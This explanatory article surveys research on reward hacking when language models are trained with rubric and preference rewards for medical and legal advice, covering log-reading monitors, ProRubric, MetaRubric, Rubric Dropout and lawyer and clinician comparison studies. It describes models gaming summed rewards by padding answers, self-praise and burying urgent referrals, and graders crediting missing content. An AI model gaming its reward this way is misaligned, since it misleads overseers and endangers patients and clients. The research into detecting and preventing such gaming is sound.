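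Wang, Hao and colleagues tested a different kind of monitor, an AI agent that reads the training logs and compares early answers with later ones. It had the questions, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but no information about which bias the researchers had planted. In six runs with a planted bias, the agent's best version placed the start of the gaming within 20 steps of the reference point on average. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the gaming in three of the six runs. Each run had a single planted bias that left an obvious pattern in the text, such as self-praise. A slow drift toward longer answers with a few more wrong facts would be harder to spot.

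## Changing a rubric reward so that it is harder to game

A developer can use monitoring to decide when to stop training, but getting more out of the training requires changing the reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests one such change in detail. The researchers kept the medical criteria word for word and varied how they combined the verdicts on them into a single number. They started with the usual weighted sum, which had raised a four-billion-parameter model's coverage but more than halved its appropriateness.

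### Why a sum rewards the wrong answer

A weighted sum gives each criterion a fixed number of points, regardless of how hard it is to meet or what else the answer gets right. A model can easily tell a parent to offer a sick baby fluids, because it learned that in pretraining. Deciding whether the baby needs a doctor tonight takes clinical judgment that a small model often lacks. If both earn points at the same rate, training favors the advice about fluids.

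Suppose a parent writes "My baby has a fever", and the rubric has one critical criterion worth 10 points and four others worth 5 each.

| Criterion (invented) | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says a baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more needs a doctor right away | 10 | not met | met |
| Asks the baby's age or covers each age group | 5 | met | met |
| Lists signs that mean urgent care at any age, such as trouble breathing | 5 | met | met |
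| Says to offer small feeds often | 5 | met | not met |
| Says not to overdress the baby | 5 | met | not met |
| Reward when the points are added | | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reward when the first three criteria must hold together | | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Both answers earn 20 of the 30 points when the reward adds up the criteria, although the parent of a six-week-old who reads answer A might wait until morning. Points from the easy criteria make up for the missed decision. If the first three criteria are grouped so that they earn their 20 points only when all three are met, answer A gets only the 10 points for feeding and clothing.

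Grouping also changes which improvements pay. For a criterion in a group, a small rise in the chance of meeting it raises the expected reward at this rate:

rate = (the group's points / all points) × (the chance that every other criterion in the group holds)

Suppose the model meets the critical criterion in 10% of its answers and each of the other two criteria in the group in 90%. Under the sum, a ten-percentage-point improvement adds 0.033 to the average reward if it is on the critical criterion and 0.017 if it is on an easy one. In the group, it adds 0.054 and 0.006, so improving on the critical criterion raises the average reward nine times as much as improving on an easy one, instead of twice as much. The formula assumes that the model meets each criterion independently of the others, which the researchers call an idealization.

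### Length, grader and data as other explanations

The trained answers averaged about 11,700 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, so length was an obvious possible cause of the problem. The researchers halved the limit on response length and trained again. The new answers were 42% shorter, but their appropriateness score was 27.1, barely above the 26.0 of the full-length answers, perhaps because a shorter answer can still leave out the decision.

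A biased judge could also have produced the drop. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the main results, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Luna score the same answers from eleven models. It ranked the models in a similar order (a correlation of 0.84) but gave much lower scores, such as 33.7 instead of 54.1 for the untrained model. Appropriateness also fell when the judge came from the same family as the training grader, but by only 8.2 points instead of 28.1. A developer who tracks progress with such a judge could therefore miss most of the decline.

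To test the data, the researchers trained the same model without the reward, having it imitate example answers published with the RubricHub questions. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, 12 points above the untrained model. Changing the reward's weights didn't help. With triple weight on critical criteria, no weight on formatting and duplicates, and a penalty for unnecessary tests, training on the weighted sum still ended at 25.3.

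The last control was a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for drifting away from the original model. At the two weaker settings, appropriateness stayed between 25.8 and 27.9 while coverage fell. At the strongest setting, appropriateness recovered to 49.3, but coverage was only 28.4 and the answers were nearly as short as before training, so the model had learned very little.

### Criteria that must hold together

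The researchers' own method, ProRubric, applies the grouping idea to whole rubrics. Before training, a language model sorts a question's 20 to 30 criteria into two to five groups that follow the steps of a consultation, such as ruling out an emergency, planning tests and deciding what happens next. It rewrites each group as a short paragraph ending with a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. During training, the grading model gives one verdict per group, and the group earns all its criteria's points or none.

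A failure clause is stricter than negative points. In a sum, an answer can offset a five-point penalty by meeting one more easy five-point criterion. Once a failure clause applies, nothing else in the group can restore the group's points. The researchers checked the effect before training by adding an unwarranted high-risk test to the untrained model's answers. The summed reward rose by only 0.3 points, while the ProRubric reward fell by 5.8.

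| Reward used to train the 4B model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness lost with the sum, and its coverage was also higher than the sum's. On the fever question, the model trained with ProRubric gave an answer half as long as the one from the model trained with the sum, and the judge found that this shorter answer met both of the physicians' criteria. In an eight-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 before training to 45.8 with ProRubric and 29.5 with the sum.

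The simplest alternative, having the grader read the whole checklist and give one overall score, did just as well. Appropriateness reached 36.7, and 47.6 in the larger model. This implicit aggregation also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, and it needs no grouping or rewriting, so a developer might try it first. Failure clauses added only 2.3 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Giving partial credit for a group worked about as well as all or nothing (36.3), so strictness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. All the better rewards stopped giving credit for each criterion separately.

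Strict grouping can also remove the differences in reward that GRPO learns from. When the researchers put every criterion into a single group, every answer got the same reward in about two thirds of the sets of eight answers to a question.

ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so a model can make up for a missed decision with points from other groups. One training question is about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the question's 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that treats the accident as non-urgent fails the first group but can earn the other 174 of 233 points, a reward of 0.75. The trained model's answers were also still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

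### Whether the untrained model is merely cautious

ProRubric's appropriateness score of 36.8 is well below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers argue that the untrained model scores high because it gives conservative answers that fail most of the requirements, and that ProRubric balances the two scores better than the sum does. The untrained model's coverage is only 26.6, so it does leave a lot out, and a short answer has less text in which to bury a referral.

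But their own results count against the reply. One of the physicians' criteria for the fever question is that the answer not be overly alarmist, so sending everyone to the emergency room wouldn't meet it. The model that imitated example answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric, so better coverage doesn't have to make answers less appropriate. Imitation had other drawbacks, including a 5.7-point drop on a medical exam, where ProRubric's score barely fell. Imitation's success may also depend on the examples, since Gunjal and colleagues got poor results from imitating HealthBench's answers.

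The judges that compared whole answers without a rubric also disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answer to the untrained model's in 67% of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. So it is unclear whether ProRubric improved the model's medical advice or only damaged it less than the sum did.

Combining ProRubric with a mild KL penalty looks more promising. At a setting where the sum still collapsed to 27.9, ProRubric kept appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5, with answers of about 4,900 characters. The researchers say they chose to highlight such settings after seeing the results.

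### When the grader misses the fault

No way of combining verdicts works if the verdicts are wrong. In a legal example, *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the 2025 qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment in a case. To pass, they need at least 50 points out of 100 and no cardinal errors. A fundamental mistake therefore fails a candidate whatever the total, much as a failure clause would.

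The official examining committee and GPT-4o marked the three drafts separately. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis and eight criteria taken from the committee's documents.

| Marks for the draft judgment | Bielik (Polish open model) | Claude 4 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, total out of 100 | 8 | 30 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, total out of 100 | 85 | 90 | 88 |
| Committee, use of legal provisions (out of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
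| GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (out of 30) | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Committee, style and language (out of 10) | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o, style and language (out of 10) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The committee found errors in all three drafts that were serious enough that it would have disqualified them. Between them, the drafts cited nonexistent articles and misapplied real ones, and GPT-4.1 analyzed a legal problem that wasn't in the case. Its draft looked so professional that the committee at first took it for a sound judgment. GPT-4o's assessment of the language in the two better drafts was fairly close to the committee's, but it missed almost all the legal errors.

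Marking every answer 50 points too high would do no harm in GRPO, but GPT-4o's marks for law were already near the maximum. A draft that cited the right provisions could gain at most two more points from GPT-4o, compared with 30 from the committee. A model trained on GPT-4o's marks could therefore gain more by improving the structure of its judgments than by improving the law in them.

The evidence is only three drafts from one exam, marked by one older grading model. That model, GPT-4o, also marked on broad scales, such as 0 to 30, and model graders do better when they check single criteria. The committee appears to have known that the drafts came from language models, which may have made it stricter, although citing nonexistent articles would count against any candidate.

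All-or-nothing groups may also suit law less well than medicine. In *SoK*, a survey of how to grade open-text legal answers, Nagl (2026) explains that German examiners are not allowed to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. They also can't penalize an error twice by marking down later reasoning that is wrong only because of an earlier step. A group that includes the criterion "concludes that the landlord's notice is invalid" would void an answer that argues the opposite well. The rule against double penalties matters less for advice, since careful reasoning about the wrong deadline doesn't help a tenant. According to Nagl, no study has tested a model grader on alternative solutions or on errors that follow from earlier ones.

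### Stronger graders and evidence in the answer

The most obvious fix is a better grading model. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a better grader gave much less credit for content the answers lacked, but it didn't stop the answers from getting worse where the rubric was incomplete. Better graders can also cost much more. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the cost of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini, so they used Sonnet only for periodic checks and had GPT-4o-mini grade the training answers.

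Newer small, cheap graders still make the same mistakes. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and used GPT-5.5 to delete the content that one criterion required, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements, the graders kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, so deleting the required content instead lowered the rates by only 11.1 and 25.2 percentage points. However, GPT-5.5 may sometimes have left traces of the required content.

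In one example, a patient with a new stent asks how often to have checkups and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the assistant to ask where the patient lives. The assistant says only that guidelines differ between regions and gives no schedule, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

MetaRubric has the grader give each criterion three scores between 0 and 1: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required information or action is in the answer, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit for that criterion. For the earlier criterion about getting urgent help if firm pressure doesn't stop the bleeding, an answer that says only to keep gauze nearby might get 0.8 for satisfying it and 0.9 for support, but 0.1 for containing the advice, so it earns 0.1.

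The whole answer's rubric score also can't exceed a score for how well the evidence supports all of its claims, and an answer that is padded, incoherent or off topic can lose up to half its reward. Because the same grader gives all these scores and could be lenient on each, Fan and Yoon also use a check that doesn't depend on it, in which a small language model reads only the answer and then answers multiple-choice questions about the facts the answer should contain. MetaRubric also trains on pairs of questions that differ in one fact, such as the patient's age, and rewords unclear criteria during training.

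On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, a four-billion-parameter model scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with MetaRubric. On questions about medical research abstracts, it answered 78.4% correctly with MetaRubric and 72.4% after ordinary GRPO. Some of this gain may be unrelated to the reward, because Dr. GRPO, a variant of the update method, reached 13.3 and 76.6% without MetaRubric's changes. Removing only the evidence checks lowered the HealthBench score by 1.2 points.

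Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once, and no physician read the answers. They also didn't test appropriateness, so it is unknown whether evidence checks prevent the long, unfocused answers that the sum produced.

### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout scores answers on a different part of the rubric at every training step, without changing the rubric or the grader. Many rubrics contain stock criteria such as "well organized", which a model can learn to satisfy by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary. If such a criterion counts only some of the time, this trick raises the reward less reliably.

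At each training step, the method drops a random share of a question's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. It scores all 16 answers to the question on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their scores with one another. The grader already marks the full list in one request, so dropping criteria requires no extra grading.

On average, dropping criteria shrinks an answer's lead over its group without changing the order of the answers. What it adds is noise, which is greatest for answers that owe their lead to one criterion. If an answer leads on several criteria by *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and the method drops each with probability *f*, the variance of its total lead is:

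variance = *f*(1 − *f*) × (*a*₁² + *a*₂² + …)

Suppose one answer leads by 10 points on a single criterion and another leads by 2 points on each of five. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both leads average 5 points. But the standard deviation is 5 points for the first answer and 2.2 for the second, so training gets a steadier signal for broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established result.

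Dropout is less suited to advice, where the one criterion that separates a good answer from a bad one may be whether it tells the user to see a doctor tonight. Dropout also makes that signal noisy, because it ignores the criterion in about half of the training steps. ProRubric treats such a criterion as decisive. The researchers mention exempting essential criteria from dropout as a possible extension but didn't try it.

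In one experiment, models trained on RubricHub's medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader were tested on HealthBench's hardest questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring the answers. Without dropout, the eight-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. Dropping about 50% of the rubric's criteria raised that later average to 30.1%, but dropping 60% lowered it to 27.7%, perhaps because too few criteria were left. The share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude rejected fell from 40.4% to 37.2%. In science, where the model without dropout declined much further, the gain from dropout was 7 points.

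Criterion dropout hardly changed the best score during training (31.5% with half the criteria dropped). It mainly slows the decline after that peak, so a developer who could recognize the peak and stop there would do about as well without dropout.

The medical gains may also be due to chance. Nearly every result comes from a single run, but the four-billion-parameter medical model had two runs with half the criteria dropped. One averaged 26.2% and the repeat averaged 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the model without dropout.

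A refinement called Block Dropout removes criteria with similar wording together, so that a near-copy can't keep rewarding the same trick. If two criteria have the same requirement, dropping each independently with probability one half removes the requirement a quarter of the time, while dropping them as a pair removes it half the time. Block Dropout did better in all six comparisons that the researchers report, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. In the earlier pair of runs with the four-billion-parameter medical model, it did worse by 1.1 points.

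The researchers also tried putting more weight on the criteria that best separate the answers in a group. This ended at 27.0%, below the model with no repair. This result and the failed reweighting in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggest that adjusting weights alone is unlikely to stop a model from gaming a summed reward.

### Penalties for faults and for length

Rubrics put few points on errors. Adding penalties seems likely to help, but someone first has to anticipate the errors. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for them before training. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion in the rubric but has a serious defect. For example, when asked for the capital of France, it might correctly name Paris but place it in Asia. If a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric until the bad answer loses points,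 and a reviewer checks that the valid criteria are still there. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average across nine test sets, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass. Models trained on the repaired rubrics performed best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The nine test sets cover general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, chat and safety, but none is devoted to medicine or law. In those fields, the attacking model would have to be able to identify dangerous errors, and the judge would have to detect them. A physician or lawyer could take the attacking model's place by reading answers that score full marks and adding criteria for whatever is wrong with them.

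A program can easily measure an answer's length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that evaluations of leading models now penalize longer answers on HealthBench, and cites OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test based on real clinicians' chats. In a test, such a penalty keeps a model from ranking higher by writing more.

A length penalty has a weaker record in training. Every rubric-trained model in that paper already had one, which reduced the reward in proportion to the number of tokens beyond 4,096, up to 0.5 at 8,192 tokens. This didn't prevent the collapse, perhaps because the threshold was too high. At roughly four characters per token, the average answer from the model trained on the sum was under 3,000 tokens, so most answers probably weren't penalized. Halving the length limit made answers shorter but no more appropriate. A harsher penalty could teach a model to leave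 out warnings as easily as padding.

The researchers had more success with a penalty stated in words, a fixed criterion added to every rubric that required the answer to address what the person asked, stay in scope and suit the asker. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2 for the sum and from 36.8 to 43.1 for ProRubric, without lowering coverage. They don't credit the improvement to ProRubric, because the criterion requires nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria in the test.

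The criterion also worked mostly as a length penalty. The training grader marked it as not met for 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Padding those answers with rubric terms raised the figure to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rechecked a sample of the failures among answers that had only gained detail and judged 67.3% of those failures unjustified. A narrower criterion, such as "the first two sentences say whether to seek care now", might target the buried referral directly, but the researchers didn't test one.

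## Collecting expert comparisons and training on them

A physician or lawyer who compares two finished answers can react to faults that no rubric writer foresaw. But the developer learns only which answer the expert preferred, and has to turn thousands of these preferences into a reward for answers that no expert will see.

### Recording a choice

*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where clinicians compare language models' answers to their own questions. A clinician signs in with professional credentials and types a question, for example about how long a patient should take two blood-thinning drugs after a stent. The site picks two models at random and shows their answers side by side without naming them. The clinician can prefer either answer, call it a tie or reject both, and can add a reason.

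A developer who wants training data would do much the same, but would usually sample both answers from the model in training. Hiding the source still matters if one answer comes from a person or a rival model, since the physicians in the HealthTap experiment seemed to rate answers lower when they knew a model had written them. The order of the two answers should also be random, so that any habit of picking the left-hand one cancels out.

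The option to reject both answers is important because, without it, experts have to prefer one even when both are wrong. One MedArena clinician who asked about a microscope image commented that both answers were wrong and that one model had mistaken brain tissue for liver.

Experts also need to know what "better" means, because one physician may pick the more thorough answer and another the one a patient could follow. *IIMedGPT*, a medical model from 2025, has written criteria for safety, which includes accuracy and declining some requests, and fluency, which includes simplifying complex information for patients. Criteria like these narrow the judgment but are not a rubric, because the expert still weighs everything together.

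### From choices to scores

The standard way to turn choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, then

*P*(expert prefers A to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

The chance that an expert picks one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. With no gap, the expert is equally likely to pick either answer. A gap of 0.7 gives the higher-scoring answer a 67% chance of being picked, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding the same amount to every score would leave the gaps unchanged, so researchers often make the scores sum to zero.

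The gaps also add up. If A leads B by 0.7 and B leads C by 0.7, A leads C by 1.4, and the model predicts that experts will prefer A to C 80% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. The model fails when experts prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for clarity and C to A for brevity, because no scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Fitted scores cover only the answers that experts compared. To score new answers, the developer trains a reward model on the same formula. For each pair, the reward model scores both answers to the question, and the penalty is −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability that its scores gave to the expert's actual choice. The penalty is 0.47 if the preferred answer scored 0.5 above the other, and 0.97 if it scored 0.5 below. Once trained, the reward model can score all 16 answers in a GRPO group, as a grading model does with a rubric.

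A second method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. *MedLLM* (2026) explains that DPO rewrites the reward in terms of the assistant itself, and that it optimizes the same objective if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The reward for an answer becomes

reward = β × ln(*P*(answer, model in training) / *P*(answer, original model))

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. An answer earns a high reward if training has made it much more likely than it used to be. The penalty for each pair is the same as before, with these rewards as the scores. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely. The gap in reward is 0.46, and the penalty has fallen from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.49.

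DPO is simple and takes little compute, but it may not make a model's advice more accurate. *MedLLM* tested it on a medical model with only about 0.1 billion parameters. Training greatly widened the gap between the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, but accuracy hardly changed because the model could already make the distinctions that training strengthened. Likewise, training on a physician's preference for the right warfarin advice may do little to improve a model's advice on another drug if it hasn't already learned the right advice for that drug. Larger models have more knowledge before DPO, so the result may not apply to them.

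### Lawyers judging the same work in two ways

*JudgmentBench* is the most direct test of whether experts' comparisons or rubrics give the better signal. Yang and colleagues at Stanford, Snorkel AI (a data company) and Harvey (which makes AI tools for law firms) had practicing lawyers judge answers to the same 30 legal tasks, both by comparing them and by scoring them against rubrics. Former lawyers at large firms wrote the tasks for Harvey. Sixteen concern transactions, such as revising a clause in a client's favor, and 14 litigation, such as drafting questions for jurors. None involves a member of the public asking for help.

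Each task needed answers of known quality, and using the lawyers' opinions to define quality would have been circular. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write 50 answers to each task at each of three levels. The instructions set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, all to "excellent", all to "good" or all to "intermediate". A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic. GPT-5.4 preferred excellent answers to good ones 69% of the time and good ones to intermediate ones 67% of the time. Other ways of making the levels gave clearer differences, but the researchers wanted the comparisons to be hard.

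Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience took part. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each of the three levels, without knowing which was which, and either scored all three with the task's rubric or chose the better answer in each of the three pairs. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, so none judged the same task both ways. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices, and the choices took less than half as long.

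The researchers then checked how often each method put the higher level first.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Single judgments that favored the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all lawyers | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks where the pooled result put excellent above good | 83.3% | 53.3% |
| Tasks where it put good above intermediate | 93.3% | 60.0% |
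| Tasks where it put excellent above intermediate | 96.7% | 56.7% |

For rubrics, a "judgment" records which of a lawyer's two scores was higher, with a tie counting as half. The rank correlation for a task is 1 if the pooled judgments put the three levels in the right order, 0.5 if they swap two neighbors and −1 if they reverse the order. An average of 0.908 therefore means that the judgments ordered the levels correctly for most but not all tasks, while an average of 0.150 is only slightly better than random ordering.

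### What pooling does to a small advantage

The lawyers' choices were right only two times in three, yet the pooled order was right on most tasks. Pooling explains most of this difference between the first two rows. The 30 tasks and three pairs of levels make 90 groups, with an average of 17 choices in each.

Suppose 17 lawyers judge independently and each is right with probability *p*. At least nine of them must be right for the majority to be right, which happens with probability

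*P*(majority right) = sum over *k* from 9 to 17 of C(17, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)¹⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(17, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* lawyers out of 17. With *p* = 0.669, the majority is right 92.8% of the time. With *p* = 0.542, it is right 63.8% of the time. A gap of 13 percentage points between single judgments becomes a gap of 29 points between majorities.

The comparisons came close to this, with the pooled choices putting 91% of the pairs of levels in the right order. The rubrics did worse than the formula predicts, at 57%. One reason is that researchers average rubric scores rather than voting, so the formula is only approximate for them. A more basic reason is that pooling helps only if the typical judgment on a task favors the better answer. If a task's rubric gives more points to good answers than to excellent ones, having more lawyers use it will make the wrong order more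 certain.

The 66.9% figure is more relevant for training, because a developer would rarely pay 17 lawyers to judge the same question and would normally collect one choice on each of many different pairs. About a third of those labels would contradict the intended order. A reward model can still learn from them because random errors tend to cancel out. But features that regularly accompany preferred answers do not cancel out, whether or not they make the advice better.

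### Length as an explanation

Length is an obvious candidate in *JudgmentBench*, where the excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. Picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the comparisons, more often than any lawyer in the study did. Length might also explain some of the model graders' results. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the intended order in 89.0% of comparisons, against 66.9% for the lawyers, but in only 46.5% of its judgments with a rubric.

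The lawyers clearly weren't just choosing the longer answer, or they would have picked the excellent one far more often. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new version of the weaker one that was longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 choices between these revised versions of pairs they had judged before. They chose the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

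The researchers split the original advantage with a simple model. Before the change, the excellent answer benefits from its other qualities (*Q*) and its length (*L*). Afterward, length counts against it:

0.703 = 0.5 + *Q* + *L*
0.437 = 0.5 + *Q* − *L*

This gives *L* = 0.133 and *Q* = 0.070, so length accounts for about 66% of the 20.3-point advantage over chance. The 95% interval is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

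The model implies that lawyers would prefer the excellent answer 57.0% of the time if both answers had the same length. At that rate, a majority of 17 independent lawyers would prefer the excellent answer only 72% of the time, instead of 93%. The 57.0% and the rubrics' 54.2% don't show that the two methods are about equal, because the researchers never reversed the lengths for the rubric scores, and the 57.0% comes from a small group of lawyers and only from pairs with an excellent answer.

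Yang and colleagues don't call this a bias, which seems reasonable. Good legal work often covers exceptions and ambiguities, so a longer answer may be better. Rewriting a weak answer to make it longer may also have improved it. And the lawyers' preference for the longer answer didn't grow with the difference in length. Whatever the reason for the preference, a model will learn to write longer answers if those win in training, and the earlier experiments with rubrics suggest what can follow.

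### The rubrics and the intended order

The comparison also depends on the rubrics Harvey supplied, which have between two and 26 criteria each. Two answers from different quality levels tied on a criterion about three quarters of the time. When they didn't tie, the better answer scored higher only slightly more often than the worse one. Between excellent and good answers, for example, the excellent answer scored higher 13.3% of the time and the good answer 11.1%. Criteria written after reading a few excellent and intermediate answers might separate the levels much better.

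The intended order may not be the right standard either. When GPT-5.4 scored the answers with the rubrics, the excellent ones earned the most points for content (10.3 on average, compared with 9.4 for intermediate ones) but also lost the most to deductions (3.0 compared with 1.9). Harvey's rubrics take points off for invented content and irrelevant material, among other faults. GPT-5.4's scores put excellent above intermediate on 37% of the tasks with the deductions and 83% without them. The deductions may have been noise, or the longer answers may have contained more faults and deserved the deductions, in which case the "excellent" answers weren't always better. Removing the deductions made little difference when the lawyers did the scoring.

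Nagl makes the related objection that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers tend to differ in which issues they cover, the thing a rubric checks. In support, he describes a study of 205 student scripts from four US law exams, in which GPT-5 reproduced the professors' grades no better when it compared scripts in pairs with the rubric than when it scored them one at a time.

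Yang and colleagues tested mixed answers, such as ones with excellent precision and intermediate nuance. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs, and comparisons still beat rubrics, by 58% to 45%. So for that grader, the advantage doesn't depend on the six qualities rising and falling together, but no lawyer judged the mixed answers.

The lawyers' experience also made a difference, though not in the direction a developer paying for seniority would hope.

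| Years of experience | Lawyers | Comparisons that favored the higher level | Rubric judgments that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 3 | 74.6% | 64.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 14 | 74.3% | 55.5% |
| 8 to 11 | 15 | 67.5% | 55.5% |
| 12 to 15 | 7 | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| 16 to 19 | 3 | 63.7% | 55.0% |
| 20 or more | 7 | 55.7% | 50.6% |

Comparisons did better in every group, but their advantage was smallest among the most senior lawyers, whose choices were close to evenly split. Although that group had only seven people, if senior lawyers see little difference between the levels, the levels may reflect what Claude does when told to be excellent more than what experienced lawyers value. Or senior lawyers may be less patient with long answers, which would also make the advantage smaller.

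Yang and colleagues tested which judgments recover a known order, but they did not train a model on either signal. A reward that orders answers well can still be easy for a model to exploit.

### How well reward models predict legal preferences

Training on comparisons adds another source of error, because the reward model must predict which answer a lawyer would choose. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measures this error with 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal questions. The questions range from reciting statutes and predicting criminal sentences to drafting indictments.

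The researchers built these pairs from rubrics and automatic scores, not from lawyers' free choices. Annotators with legal training first wrote a rubric for each question. About 30 models answered the questions, and a program or a grading model scored the answers. The researchers paired answers whose scores differed clearly, but not by so much that the comparison was trivial. An annotator checked each pair against the rubric, and the researchers kept only the pairs where the annotator agreed with the automatic scores. The benchmark therefore leaves out cases where a lawyer would have overruled the rubric, which are the cases where comparisons are most useful.

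Claude Opus 4.7, a general model prompted to judge, picked the right answer 86.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best conventional reward model, which outputs only a score, reached 78.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that conventional reward models did worse because developers train them on everyday preferences, which transfer poorly to law. A language model specialized in law reached only 74.7%, so knowing how to answer legal questions didn't make it a better judge of answers.

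Giving the judge a reference answer helped a great deal.

| Judge | Right without a reference answer | Right with one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% |

Having the judge write its own rubric first did not reliably help, and it lowered Kimi K2.5's accuracy by almost nine points. The researchers think these rubrics were too general, with criteria such as clarity and completeness where a lawyer would name the legal issue.

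Training a dedicated legal reward model also gave disappointing results. Huang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 39,000 pairs of answers, with GPT-5.2 choosing the better answer in each pair. Trained as a conventional reward model with the Bradley–Terry penalty, it scored 73.0%, below the 75.7% it scored with only instructions and no training. A version that writes out its judgment scored 79.0%. The untrained model scored higher than both, at 82.3%, when given a reference answer. Training did help with a different starting model, by five to seven points. Because GPT-5.2 chose the preferred answers, this experiment can't show what 39,000 choices by lawyers would have achieved.

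Preferred answers are also about a third longer than rejected ones on average, and almost twice as long for questions about decisions and sentences. Part of any judge's accuracy may therefore come from favoring longer answers.

The researchers checked whether accuracy on these pairs matters in use. They had a small model write four answers to each of 100 questions from two other legal tests, and had ten judges pick the best. Judges that ranked higher on the benchmark generally picked better answers (a rank correlation of 0.98), but the gains were small. The best judge raised the average score from 51.0 to 54.3, and the worst lowered it slightly. Choosing among four answers puts far less pressure on a reward than thousands of training steps do, so the test doesn't show whether a model could learn to fool these judges.

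### What clinicians choose

By November 2025, 357 clinicians had made 1,571 choices among 12 models on MedArena. Most of their questions were about treatment, individual cases, paperwork or explaining things to patients, and only a third asked for the kind of medical facts found in exams. The median choice took 55 seconds, which is longer than the few seconds Wu and colleagues say people spend on a public site, but too short to look much up.

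Clinicians gave a reason for only 153 of the choices. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Clinicians may have cited accuracy less because they often found both answers accurate and decided on something else. But a reward model is trained only on the choices, so it would learn about detail from more pairs than it would about accuracy. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may too often prefer answers that are persuasive but wrong.

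To see whether presentation influenced the choices, the researchers added terms for length, headings, lists, bold type and citations to the Bradley–Terry model. Preferred answers were longer (a median of 4,386 characters, versus 3,804), but once the model accounted for the other terms, length no longer predicted the choice, while bold type did. If two models were equally strong, the answer with one standard deviation more bold type would win about 65% of the time. Lists slightly lowered an answer's chance of winning.

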